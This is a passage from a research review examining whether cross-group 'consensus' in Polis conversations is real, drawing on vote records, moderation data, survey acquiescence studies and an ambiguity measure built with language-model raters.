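Blair and colleagues found more direct evidence in BG2050, a real Polis conversation with 371 statements. When they calculated the consensus scores using the groups that Polis had reported, their results matched the official scores almost perfectly. They then formed their own groups from the same votes, imitating the Polis method as closely as they could. Tau between the two rankings fell to 0.773, so about one pair of statements in nine changed order. The largest change in a statement's score was 0.565, on a scale from 0 to 1.

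The votes were the same. The difference came from forming the groups all at once, whereas Polis updates them as votes arrive. Gelauff had the same problem and could not recover the official groups from exported votes, because the export keeps only the final state. Every trial in the election experiments also formed groups all at once. Polis's gradual updating might make its groups steadier than those in the experiments, or it might preserve a bad early grouping, and the results don't show which.

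BG2050 is probably more fragile than most conversations. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* excluded what seems to be the same data set because it had far more statements than voters. Still, a change of 0.565 without any change in opinion is hard to dismiss.

The choice between the product and max-min agreement seems to matter less. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) kept Polis's own two groups fixed in four data sets and found that the two formulas gave closely matching results.

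In a conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, scores that treat groups differently told quite different stories. It had 54 statements and 339 voters, and people had cast 15.7% of the possible votes. Each of the three scores picked a different winner:

| Score | Top statement, in brief | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Polis | Customers will have to pay more and may start spending less | 59% |
| *p*-mean | No business should be able to pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
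| Pairwise disagreement | Something must be done about income inequality, and this is a good if imperfect start | 72% |

A journalist who reported only the top statement could write that people on all sides worried about prices, or that they welcomed the new wage as a start. Either report would mislead readers about the conversation, even though it described the statement accurately. Blair and colleagues prefer the *p*-mean choice to the Polis one because the *p*-mean choice had more approval and its approvers disagreed more with each other on other statements. But nobody has the missing votes, so they rightly treat this case as a description and not as a test. The statements averaged only about 53 votes each, so an approval rate has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

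### Which statements would survive

Some statements keep high support in every group under almost any regrouping. If 90% of all participants agree with a statement, there are too few dissenters to bring agreement below 80% in a group that contains half the participants, or below 67% in a group that contains 30%. If only 59% agree, as with the Polis winner in Seattle, support in a group of half the participants could be as low as 18%, so the statement's rank depends on how the software divides participants into groups.

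If everyone voted, a statement with around 90% agreement from a few hundred voters would very probably remain a point of agreement, though its rank might change. This assumes that the people who saw the statement were similar to those who did not. A statement with 60% or 70% agreement, or with only a few dozen votes, could easily drop off the list. Even a statement with 90% agreement could drop off if one of the groups is small, because a group with a tenth of the participants could contain all of the dissenters and keep it off the list.

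## What the vote records of 119 Polis conversations show

The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* describes a hypothetical Polis conversation in which a thousand people write a hundred statements and split 50–50 on every one. According to the FAQ, this "never seems to" happen, because a majority, or nearly everyone, always agrees with some statements. The project presents this as common ground being revealed, but it could also result from which statements people write and which ones conveners accept.

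Gelauff has the best evidence on apparent consensus in Polis. He found no earlier large-scale study of Polis results, so he conducted one using published vote records.

### Where the records came from

Nobody keeps an index of Polis conversations, partly because anyone can run the software on their own server. Gelauff searched the web and digital archives for mentions of conversations, and downloaded the data wherever the convener had made it public. This gave him 329 sets of files. He removed duplicates, two demonstrations and a nearly empty file, and added a conversation published as a spreadsheet, which left him with 271 conversations and 8.6 million votes.

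He then dropped 94 conversations with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, 2 with suspicious votes and 6 that he quarantined. That left 119, with about 6.5 million votes inside their voting periods. The median conversation had 332 participants and stayed active for 11 days.

The collection is uneven, which limits how far its averages can be trusted. The German left-wing movement Aufstehen, which in 2018 asked its early supporters what it should stand for, accounts for over 33,000 participants and nearly a third of the votes. DEMDIS, a Slovak organisation, ran 22 of the 119 conversations. Conveners also chose whether to publish their data, and those whose conversations went badly may have been less willing to do so. Gelauff says the range of his findings is more informative than the exact percentages.

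The files list every vote with its time and voter, and every statement with its author and final moderation status. They almost never show when a moderator made a decision, and they don't show which statements a participant saw but didn't vote on.

### Participants' statements and the convener's

Of the 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. Statements written by participants did better than those prepared by conveners. The table covers statements with at least seven votes.

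| Who wrote the statement | Share of statements with majority agreement | Share of votes that were disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (approved statements) | 84.2% | 17.0% |
| The convener, before opening | 70.1% | 29.4% |

The 70.1% counts each of the 2,805 opening seeds equally. Gelauff got 70.7% when he counted each conversation equally, so the lower rate is not due to a few conversations with many seeds. The vote percentages are more sensitive to a few conversations, because pooling votes gives the largest ones a lot of weight.

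Agreement is common for every kind of statement, and participants' statements draw noticeably less disagreement than seeds do. These two patterns may have different causes. For example, if people tend to agree with whatever they read, that would raise agreement with both seeds and participants' statements, but it would not explain the gap between them.

### Authors who write what others will accept

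In *Polis & the Political Process* (2020), Smith, O'Brien and colleagues think that people "naturally seek" to write statements likely to win agreement. They base this reasonable but untested guess on a conversation about data-driven political campaigning that the British think tank Demos ran with the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. Gelauff similarly suggests that participants who see one statement after another that is easy to agree with may feel pressure to add more of the same.

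But authors could produce the same numbers without trying to please anyone. Suppose that on every question 90% of participants hold one view and 10% hold the opposite. If the authors are ordinary participants who write down what they think, nine statements in ten will come from the majority and win its agreement. The average rate of disagreement will be

$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 18\%$$

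These figures are close to the observed 84.2% and 17.0%. Questions in real conversations are more varied than this, and some people pass, so the match doesn't show that authors are sincere, but it does mean we can't infer from the agreement rates alone that they are trying to please.

If authors write what they think, the agreement is partly due to participants really sharing many opinions. If authors hold back what they expect others to reject, the participants may be more divided than the statements suggest. The vote records can't separate these two explanations, but someone could do so by asking people for their opinions privately, before they have seen any statements, and then comparing these with what they submit.

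In Gelauff's collection, 15.8% of participants wrote at least one statement, somewhat more than the one in ten that the Computational Democracy Project gives as typical. Participants who wrote none may agree with the statements others wrote and still have different concerns.

### Conveners who write to divide

A convener has reasons to write statements that split people. The *Seed Comments* page of Polis' documentation recommends that conveners submit seed statements on both sides of the issue. In *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a set of field notes written up with ChatGPT, an experienced facilitator describes the role as trying to "divide and articulate".

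In the 90–10 example, if a convener wrote one statement for each side of every question, exactly half of the statements would win a majority. The observed rate of 70.1% is about halfway between that 50% and the 90% that sincere participants would get. Deliberate balance could therefore explain the whole gap between seeds and participants' statements, even if conveners balanced only half of their seeds.

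Smith and colleagues highlight four statements from the campaigning conversation in favour of deregulating political campaigns, and three of those were among Demos's 13 seeds. One of the three, which called for less regulation to make campaigning more efficient, lost by 48% to 32%. Only one of the 35 participant statements that the moderators accepted argued outright that no further regulation was needed, and it lost by 58% to 28%. Without the seeds, the conversation would have contained much less of the case against regulation and would have looked more united.

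Seed statements can also add agreement. Smith and colleagues report transparency in campaigning as a point of consensus, with about eight or nine in ten participants supporting each of four statements on it. Demos had written three of the four. Smith and colleagues note that participants said little about transparency on their own initiative, and suggest that people want it but rarely think of it unprompted. That seems right, and it means the convener's interests partly determined this item on the consensus list.

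A rough check using Gelauff's data suggests that the opening seeds won majority agreement less often than participants' statements not only because conveners write more divisively. In 61% of the conversations, the convener added statements after voting had begun, and 81.6% of these additions won majority agreement. That is close to the rate for participants' statements and higher than the rate for the opening seeds. One conversation supplied half of the additions, and without it the rate falls to 77.1%, which is still above the rate for the opening seeds.

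One reason is that some additions were probably corrected versions of participants' statements. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the additions closely matched a participant statement written earlier, while 0.2% closely matched one written later. The rest may reflect a change of purpose, since a convener who has already laid out the dispute can use later additions to clarify wording or fill gaps.

The field notes recommend deliberately leaving gaps in the seed set so that participants will write statements to fill them. This could also widen the difference. If the convener leaves out an obvious and popular view, an early participant will add it, and it will count as a participant statement that nearly everyone supports.

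### What moderators take out

Conveners rejected 45% of the 37,366 statements that participants submitted in 112 of the conversations, approved 38% and left the rest undecided. These were the conversations that Gelauff could sort by how much of the available list of statements participants completed. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations where participants nearly finished the list and 30% in the others. A few large conversations account for many of the rejections.

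If moderators mainly removed statements that people would have voted down, the surviving pool would look more agreeable than the submissions. Gelauff tested this with 1,212 statements that had collected at least ten votes from other participants before their rejection. He compared each with statements from the same conversation that had the same number of votes:

| | Difference for rejected statements | 95% interval |
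|---|---|---|
| Agree | −9.3 points | −14.1 to −4.4 |
| Disagree | +2.6 points | −1.0 to +6.4 |
| Pass | +6.7 points | +3.8 to +9.8 |

People mostly passed on these statements instead of disagreeing with them, as one would expect if moderators followed the official advice. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* tells conveners to reject nonsense, repeats and statements that contain more than one idea. A reader who agrees with half of a statement and dislikes the other half has good reason to pass.

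Moderation seems to explain little of the gap in disagreement between participants' statements and opening seeds. If conveners had let in every rejected statement, and all of them had drawn 2.6 points more disagreement than the approved ones, disagreement with participants' statements would have risen from 17.0% to a little over 18%. At 6.4 points, the top of the interval, it would still have been below 21%, compared with 29.4% for opening seeds.

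Rejecting repeats may even reduce the apparent agreement. A popular thought is more likely than an unpopular one to come from many people, so when moderators keep only one copy of each, they remove more popular statements than unpopular ones.

This evidence is seriously incomplete, though, because it covers only the 1,212 rejected statements that reached a vote, about 7% of all rejected statements. About half of the conversations with a known moderation policy used strict moderation. In those, a moderator could have rejected every hostile statement on arrival, and the vote records would not show it. The exported files include the text of rejected statements, so a researcher could read them or put a sample to a vote.

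Smith and colleagues show some of what strict moderation removes. Participants submitted 659 statements, and the moderators accepted 35. Just over half of the submissions were gibberish or irrelevant, such as "hjkjhkh" and "this is boring", but the moderators accepted only about one in nine of the rest. They counted "END IMMIGRATION" as off-topic, and worried that too many statements of this kind would lead later participants towards incendiary views. They made some exceptions to their rules on topic, and report that some of the more divisive statements came from the edges of the subject. A stricter reading of the topic would therefore have produced a more harmonious conversation.

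The same moderators also accepted some groups' statements more often than others'. Middle-class and working-class participants submitted usable statements at nearly the same rate, 24 and 25 per 100 people, but the moderators accepted 3.6 per 100 from the middle-class group and 1.9 from the working-class group. Participants aged 25 to 34 submitted the fewest usable statements but had the most accepted. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that both moderators were about that age and that prejudice is possible. Another explanation they offer is that the recruiting firm invited younger people first, when there were fewer earlier statements to repeat.

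These differences rest on small numbers, with fewer than ten accepted statements from the 25-to-34 group, but they could still affect the result. Working-class participants were more likely to belong to the opinion group that distrusted both politicians and regulators, so that group may have had fewer chances to put its case in its own words.

### Routing

If routing had kept many unpopular statements from getting votes by favoring agreed ones, the unpopular statements would be concentrated among those with few votes. Gelauff found that 80.2% of statements with at least one vote drew more agreement than disagreement, compared with 83.6% of those with at least fifty. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so routing can't explain much of the overall level of agreement among statements that somebody saw.

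The formula that selects which statements to show could have more effect on the vote percentages. Once participants start to reject a statement, the formula shows it to fewer people, so it adds fewer disagree votes to the total. This effect is weaker for opening seeds when the convener chooses to show them first, because people keep voting on the seeds they dislike. Some of the difference between 17.0% and 29.4% may come from this setting. The share of statements with majority agreement is less affected, since a statement needs only seven votes to count.

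Conversations held while the software bug had switched off the weighting could help test whether routing also influences what people write, as Gelauff suggests. The 48 conversations in which the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements could also help, because the order in which the software shows statements hardly matters when people reach the end of the list. In the 64 more open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on only 15%.

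If participants' statements drew just as much agreement in the conversations that people nearly completed as in the others, routing would be a much less likely cause. This comparison would not fully isolate the effect of routing, because the two kinds of conversation also differ in length and moderation.

### People who already agree

Many conversations recruit people who have something in common. Aufstehen's participants, for example, had signed up to support a movement, so they very likely agreed about a lot. A like-minded crowd agrees more with both seed statements and participants' statements. This could explain why agreement is so common, but not why seed statements draw more disagreement than participants' statements.

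The records cover only the people who took part, so we can't use them to measure how much participants differed from everyone else. The British conversation offers a partial check, because Demos recruited its participants through a survey company and analysed a sample of 997 people who matched the UK population on age, region, gender and social class. They still agreed strongly on some things. The most popular statement, that someone should verify the facts used in campaigns and hold politicians accountable for them, got 90% agreement and 4% disagreement.

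Strong cross-group agreement can therefore appear even when participants are not self-selected. The share of agreement that comes from self-selection in the other conversations is unknown, and it probably differs a lot between an open municipal consultation and a conversation that recruits from a movement's mailing list.

Participants may also influence one another after they join. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology*, they may see full or partial results while taking part, and observers have reasonably asked whether Polis surveys opinion or helps to create it. Small and colleagues conceded that no study had examined how the choice of display affects behaviour. Gelauff found that people took about 10% longer to vote against the majority than with it, and that votes against the majority took longer in 153 of 155 conversations. Social pressure might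 explain the delay, but people with unusual views might equally need longer to decide whether a statement written by someone else fits their view.

### The author's own vote

Gelauff tried to predict how authors would have voted on their own statements, to see how often the automatic agree vote might be wrong. He based each prediction on the author's votes on earlier statements and on how other people's votes on those statements correlated with their votes on the new one. If people who usually voted like the author tended to reject the author's statement, he predicted that the author would reject it too.

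He could make a prediction for 6,980 of 14,105 participant statements. In 1,289 cases, or 18.5%, it was disagreement, while Polis had recorded agreement.

Predictions of this kind are often mistaken, and someone can hold an opinion that their usual allies reject, so the predictions do not show that almost a fifth of authors disagree with their own statements. Gelauff also compared each author's predicted view of their own statement with their predicted view of the next statement they voted on. On average, the predictions were more favourable to the author's own statement, as expected if most authors mean what they write.

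The automatic vote from each statement's author did not produce the 81.7% figure, because Gelauff required ten votes from other people and the author's vote was a small share of the votes on each statement.

### What happens when voters have to choose

Only one other study in this area compares participants' contributions with the organisers' on a similar scale, and its results differ. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) examined two exercises on the pairwise voting tool All Our Ideas. The New York City Mayor's Office asked how to make the city greener, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked about priorities in education. An idea's score is the estimated chance, out of 100, that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another idea chosen at random.

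| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Ideas submitted by participants | 464 | 534 |
| Of these, accepted by the organisers | 244 | 231 |
| Participants' share of all ideas in use | 91% | 81% |
| Participants' ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |

In both exercises, participants' ideas scored lower on average than the organisers' seeds, but their scores varied more, so they included some of the best ideas and some of the worst. Salganik and Levy attribute the top-ten results to this variation and to the large number of participants' ideas. Participants' ideas took slightly fewer of the top ten places than their share of all the ideas would predict.

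Participants' contributions may look popular on Polis and ordinary on All Our Ideas because the two systems collect votes differently. A person can agree with every statement on Polis, but each vote for one idea on All Our Ideas is a vote against another, so the average score there has to be about 50 however much people like the ideas. A pleasant but unimportant suggestion would do well on Polis and badly on All Our Ideas.

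Other differences could also explain the result, however. New York took its 25 seeds from ideas it had gathered in earlier public outreach, so they had already been through a selection. A city office collecting practical proposals also has no reason to write seeds on both sides of a dispute. Testing whether the voting method explains the result would require putting the same ideas to both kinds of vote.

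In this study's interviews, an OECD official said that the top priorities were "couched in the language of principles", and one of the high-scoring ideas there was "Teach to think, not to regurgitate". New York's winning idea called for a ban on fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, to protect the city's drinking water, whereas the Mayor's Office would have written in general terms about protecting the watershed. So participants don't always win support by being vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* also found no reliable link between vagueness and cross-group agreement in Polis data, although it could not rule out that people's choices about which statements to submit had affected the result.

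### Two groups by default

Agreement across groups is interesting only if the groups really differ. In most of the conversations, Polis reported two groups, the fewest it can choose. This could mean that public issues usually have two sides, or that many of these conversations had no clear division and the software returned its minimum.

Gelauff's regrouping of the final votes is a reason to treat this pattern with caution. The share of conversations with two groups fell from 75% to 63%, and the number with five groups rose from 3 to 12. The difference comes from Polis building each grouping on the previous one. It does not come from randomness in the method's starting point, since repeated runs from different starting points gave identical groups 97.8% of the time.

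A division into groups does little to prove that the groups hold different opinions, because the software can also divide people who vote at random. Suppose 300 people toss a coin to answer each of 100 statements. Some of them will resemble one another by chance, and the software will look for the direction in which their answers differ most. If it divides them into two groups along that direction, the groups will be about 10 percentage points apart on a typical statement and around 30 points apart on the statement that separates them most. A report could then list the statements that distinguish each group, and a reader could easily invent a story about what each group believes.

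Suppose 80% of these 300 people support another statement, and their support is unrelated to which group they are in. About 80% of each group will then support it, and the consensus score will be 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. This looks like agreement across a divide, but it is just the square of the overall agreement rate and adds no information to the 80% figure.

Real conversations fall somewhere between the coin-tossing example and a bitter dispute between two camps. The share of the variation in votes that the map's first axis captures helps show where a conversation falls. It would be about 2.5% in the coin-tossing example and was 22% in the Uber conversation. Missing votes make these figures hard to compare exactly, but a difference this large leaves little doubt that the Uber groups were real. Their shared support for liability insurance is therefore stronger evidence of cross-group agreement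 than the same percentages would be if the two groups had arisen by chance.

A convener can also check the groups against data from outside the conversation. Smith and colleagues had demographic data for their participants, whom Polis had divided into three groups. The group that favoured regulation had voted to remain in the European Union by 48% to 34%, with the rest not voting. The group that distrusted regulators had voted to leave by 47% to 30%. Polis had no data on these votes, so the difference is good evidence that the groups reflected a real political divide, and that a statement popular in both had support on both sides of it.

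Members of the third group were younger and passed on 30% of statements, compared with 11% in each of the other two groups. They seem to have shared uncertainty more than opinions. A statement that supporters and opponents of regulation agreed on could still get a poor consensus score because the third group passed on it.

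## Survey and text studies of why people agree with short statements

Participants in Polis conversations agree with most of what they read, whether a convener or another participant wrote it. One possible cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers have studied for decades. Another is that many short statements are too general to object to. For example, a tenant and a landlord can both agree that housing policy should be fair even if they disagree about rents.

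### How much people agree with anything

Researchers can measure acquiescence by showing a random half of respondents a claim such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and the other half the claim that he did not. If the wording made no difference, the share who accept the first version would equal the share who reject the second.

Hill and Roberts ran this kind of experiment in 2020 with true and false news stories from the 2016 US election (*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*). Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein reanalysed the data and repeated the experiment in 2025, once on the same survey panel and once on a better one (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026). In the table, "Not sure" counts as half an acceptance.

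| Survey | Respondents | Accepted the claim | Rejected its negation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,400 | 59.3% | 44.6% | 14.7 points |
| Repeat, same panel | 2,193 | 56.1% | 44.4% | 11.7 points |
| Repeat, better panel | 3,036 | 52.3% | 47.4% | 4.9 points |

If acquiescence raises agreement equally in both versions, the error in each is half the gap. Polis shows people only one wording of a statement, so acquiescence would add about 2.5 to 7.5 points to agreement there.

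An extra 2.5 points of agreement in each group is enough to lift a statement over a threshold. If 75% of each of two groups truly support a statement, its consensus score is 0.56, and the extra points raise it to 0.60. But an effect of this size can't explain why more than four in five Polis statements got more agreement than disagreement, unless most of them would otherwise have been close to an even split.

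The effect on Polis could be smaller still, because these respondents had to judge news stories they only partly remembered. Cruz and colleagues also asked about the claim, widely covered in 2024, that immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Answers on the better panel did not differ significantly by whether the question said that the city manager had confirmed credible reports of this or denied them. However, the pass button on Polis may not reduce wording effects much, since on that panel they were strongest when respondents could answer "Not sure".

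Much of the acquiescence on the worse panel seems to have come from inattentive or fraudulent respondents. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the standard view, that less educated people acquiesce more. The original experiment appeared to confirm this only because the panel had recorded the education level of 14 respondents as −3105. Without those 14, people with postgraduate degrees acquiesced most, which was more surprising. Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on the same panel, but not on the better one, so they blame such respondents, some of whom probably didn't have the degrees they claimed. Attention checks reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

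Other research on opt-in surveys, which people volunteer for and are usually paid to complete, has found similar respondents. In Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), 78% of the respondents flagged as bogus approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare. Pew estimated that such people made up 4 to 7% of opt-in samples, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*. If 6% of participants agreed with any given statement 80% of the time, a statement with 50% support among the rest would show 51.8% support overall.

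Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found that trap questions and automated prescreening improved data quality only somewhat, but matching respondents to voter records did not reduce error.

Most Polis participants are unpaid and have little reason to click through at random. Random answers are a greater risk in a conversation that recruits through a survey company, as Demos did, or that scores agreement by demographic group, as Remesh often does. According to Pew Research Center, bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and in a 2023 study the errors for those groups were nearly twice as large as for the whole population. A few people who approve of everything could noticeably raise a small group's agreement rate and, if that group agrees least, the max-min score as well.

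### What an agree vote covers

Many survey methodologists advise against agree/disagree questions. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, compared them experimentally with questions that make people choose between alternatives. Another option is the item-specific question, whose answer choices describe the thing being measured. For example, people rate their health from excellent to bad instead of saying whether they agree that it is excellent.

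Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested the two formats in the European Social Survey. They asked the same people about the same subject twice, about an hour apart, and used the correlations between answers to estimate each format's quality. Quality here means the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's opinions on the subject. It is the product of reliability, the share of the variation that isn't random error, and validity, the share of the remainder that isn't due to people's habits with the answer scale. For an agree/disagree question about admitting immigrants of a different race or ethnic group, the average quality across 23 countries was

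$$0.92 \times 0.55 \approx 0.51$$

| Subject | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two questions) | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

A third question, about whether doctors hide the truth from patients, did badly in both formats, probably because patients can't know. Earlier comparisons had given mixed results, but these experiments were much larger. A later review, *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*, also recommends item-specific questions. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study had recently adopted them.

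Low quality doesn't mean that agreement rates are too high, because some of these habits had nothing to do with saying yes. For example, people differ in whether they read "strongly" as describing an extreme opinion or a confident one. Polis avoids this problem by having only one agree button.

The habits matter more for opinion groups. In the immigration example, 45% of the non-random variation came from how people used the scale. Habitual agreers vote alike for reasons unrelated to the topic, so Polis may put them in the same group. They may also look like moderates. *The Pragmatic American* examines the common belief that Americans support both punishing and rehabilitating criminals. It suggests that this apparent support for both may be partly an artefact of asking questions that are all worded in the same direction, because someone who agrees with everything will appear to support both.

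The item-specific format also avoids an ambiguity that arises even when respondents answer carefully. Saris and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with "my health is good" could be in excellent health or in poor health. Votes on policy can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose 25% of participants want no rise in the minimum wage, 30% want $12 an hour, 25% want $15 and 20% want $20. If everyone votes literally, "The minimum wage should go up" gets 75% agreement and "The minimum wage should be $15" gets 25%. Both results are accurate and nobody is acquiescing, but only the first statement would appear on a consensus list.

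Leaving out a downside can have as large an effect. In January 2003, Pew asked Americans whether they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% did. When Pew added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%. This 25-point difference is about five times the gap that Cruz and colleagues found on their better panel. A participant who writes "The city should build more homes" also leaves out the downsides, and usually has to, since Polis asks for one idea in 140 characters.

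### Principles and their applications

*Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960) is the classic evidence that people agree on principles but disagree on what follows from them. Political theorists of the time often wrote that democracy requires consensus on its basic principles. To find out whether this consensus existed, Prothro and Grigg interviewed a random 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They asked about five general statements, such as "Democracy is the best form of government", and then about ten specific statements derived from them.

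Between 94.7% and 98.0% of voters agreed with each general statement. None of the specific statements reached 90% agreement or 90% disagreement, and more than half were closer to an even split than to unanimity. The table shows that a majority went against the principle in some of its applications.

| Principle | Application | Where a majority went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens should have an equal chance to influence policy | Non-taxpayers may vote in referendums on tax-funded projects | Both cities |
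| Majority vote should decide who holds office | A legally elected Communist may become mayor | Both cities |
| Minorities may try to win majority support | A Communist may run for mayor | Both cities |
| Minorities may criticise majority decisions | A Communist may give a speech favouring Communism | Tallahassee |

Education brought voters closer to consensus but did not produce it. Among highly educated voters, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee still wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects.

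Acquiescence probably widened the gap between principles and applications. Agreeing was the democratic answer for all five principles, but the interviewers had worded six of the ten applications so that agreeing was the undemocratic answer. Still, a few percentage points of acquiescence can't turn 95% support into a minority. Majorities in both cities also rejected a statement that doctors' associations have a right to organise their members to vote as a bloc, even though agreeing was the democratic answer.

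The choice of applications is a bigger weakness. Several of those Prothro and Grigg wrote in 1960 were about Communists and Black candidates, and one of the two cities they surveyed was in the segregated South. Nearly everyone would presumably have supported letting a Methodist speak in favour of lower taxes. So the study shows that near-unanimous agreement on a principle can coexist with deep disagreement about particular cases, but it can't show how much people would disagree about a typical case. In *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, Femia (1979) challenged the theory and evidence of both this study and a similar one by McClosky.

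People's answers about specific cases don't necessarily predict what they will accept in practice either. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of respondents said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but white residents had made no effort to stop a Black candidate who campaigned there a few months earlier. Prothro and Grigg suggest that many people are too apathetic to act on their undemocratic opinions.

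They also found that voters in both cities were closer to an even split than to agreement on a general idea, that there is only one truth. Generality evidently doesn't guarantee consensus, so we need a way to test whether it helps.

### Measuring ambiguity

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, the 2026 study by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, treats a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies for specific cases. Ambiguity in this sense is different from disagreement about whether the statement is right. A landlord may oppose a rent freeze and still agree with tenants about what it would forbid.

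Suppose four people judge two cases against the statement "The city should protect affordable housing". In the first case, the city lets a developer replace 50 cheap flats with 200 new ones, 60 of them cheap. In the second, the city sells all its cheap flats to the highest bidder. For each case, each person says whether it fits the statement and whether it contradicts it. "Fits" and "doesn't contradict" each count as 1, the opposite answers count as 0, and the person's judgment of the case is the average of the two.

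| Rater | First case: fits? | First case: contradicts? | Judgment, first case | Judgment, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| City official | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Tenant organiser | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Student | No | No | 0.5 | 0 |

The average judgment on the first case, written x̄, is 0.625, and the disagreement score is

$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = 4 \times 0.625 \times 0.375 \approx 0.94$$

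The disagreement score, 4x̄(1 − x̄), is twice the chance that two verdicts drawn at random would conflict, which makes the highest possible score 1. Everyone thinks the second case contradicts the statement, so its disagreement score is 0. The statement's ambiguity is the average score over the cases, 0.47. A statement can also score 1 when raters don't disagree, if none of them can tell what it implies.

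Asking people to judge hundreds of statements against dozens of cases would be very expensive, so the study used language models for most of this work. One model wrote cases that comply with one statement and violate another, and invented raters with opposing interests. A second model answered as each of 30 raters.

To check the method, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a precise ban on incitement to a platitude affirming a "commitment to truth". They asked politically balanced groups of 30 Americans to apply each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Asking a model directly how vague each policy was gave a much weaker match to the human scores.

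The study also includes a set of policies, modelled on Australia's 1999 republic referendum, in which the vague-sounding policies had agreed implications and the precise-sounding ones did not. Direct vagueness ratings ranked these policies in nearly the reverse order of the case-based scores, which shows that how vague a statement sounds can be misleading. The researchers designed the set to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

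### Whether ambiguous statements win more support

The researchers expected ambiguous statements to attract more support across groups because ambiguity postpones arguments about details. They tested this on the Uber conversation and on three conversations about energy, housing and consumption from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate. In each conversation, they compared the ambiguity of statements with their max-min agreement, using the two groups that Polis had reported and leaving out statements that few people had voted on.

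Ambiguity had no stable positive correlation with cross-group support in any of the four conversations. The correlation was near zero for Uber and consumption. It was weakly negative for housing, but disappeared when statements with few votes were excluded. In the energy conversation, more ambiguous statements tended to have less cross-group support, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 over the range where the result was statistically clear.

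There is little sign that participants win support by being ambiguous. Ambiguity doesn't guarantee support in other settings either. The question in Quebec's 1995 sovereignty referendum left real doubt about what a yes vote would authorise, yet voters split almost evenly.

The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. If the simulated scores track human ones as loosely here as they did for speech policies, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.14. Each analysis covered 63 to 133 statements, so chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.17 to 0.25 in either direction. The test would be less likely to miss the same effect in all four conversations. Nobody checked the simulated scores against human judgments of Polis statements, and a language model had translated the statements from Chinese and German.

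Moderation and the exclusion of passes may also have affected the results. Moderators had removed about half the statements, probably including many of the vaguest. The agreement rates excluded passes, which the Polis score counts against a statement. If ambiguous statements draw more passes, they would do worse on the Polis score than in this analysis.

The study's second test used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that reads the opinions of a small group and writes statements the group might accept. In a British experiment in 2023, participants discussed questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and rated the system's statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers looked at 203 discussions in which at least one person started in favour and at least one started against.

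As the statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed with them and more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. These data are also observational and cover only the statements that each group had ranked highest, so statements that failed because they were too vague or too blunt may be missing.

Polis would hide most of this loss. Suppose ambiguity moves 10% of participants from "strongly agree" to "slightly agree" and another 5% from "strongly agree" to neutral. Because Polis has only agree, disagree and pass buttons, measured agreement would fall by just 5 percentage points, and the 10% who now slightly agree would count the same as those who strongly agree.

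### When the whole pool is general

These results need not conflict with Prothro and Grigg's, because the two studies made different comparisons. Prothro and Grigg compared general principles with their own applications and found far more agreement with the principles. The later study compared statements with others in the same pool and found that ambiguous statements did no better than clear ones.

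A pool's statements can all be too general to show a disagreement, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it. If Prothro and Grigg's five principles had made up a whole Polis conversation, agreement would have ranged only from 94.7% to 98.0%. Even if ambiguity had no relationship to the differences within those 3.3 points, the voters would still have disagreed about elected Communists and taxpayer-only referendums.

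The ambiguity score can't show whether real pools are like this. Its values depend on the cases and raters and are comparable only within one set-up, so a score of 0.4 in the Uber conversation doesn't mean the same thing as 0.4 in the energy conversation. To find out whether real pools are like this, someone would have to ask participants about specific cases of the statements they had agreed on, which none of these studies did.

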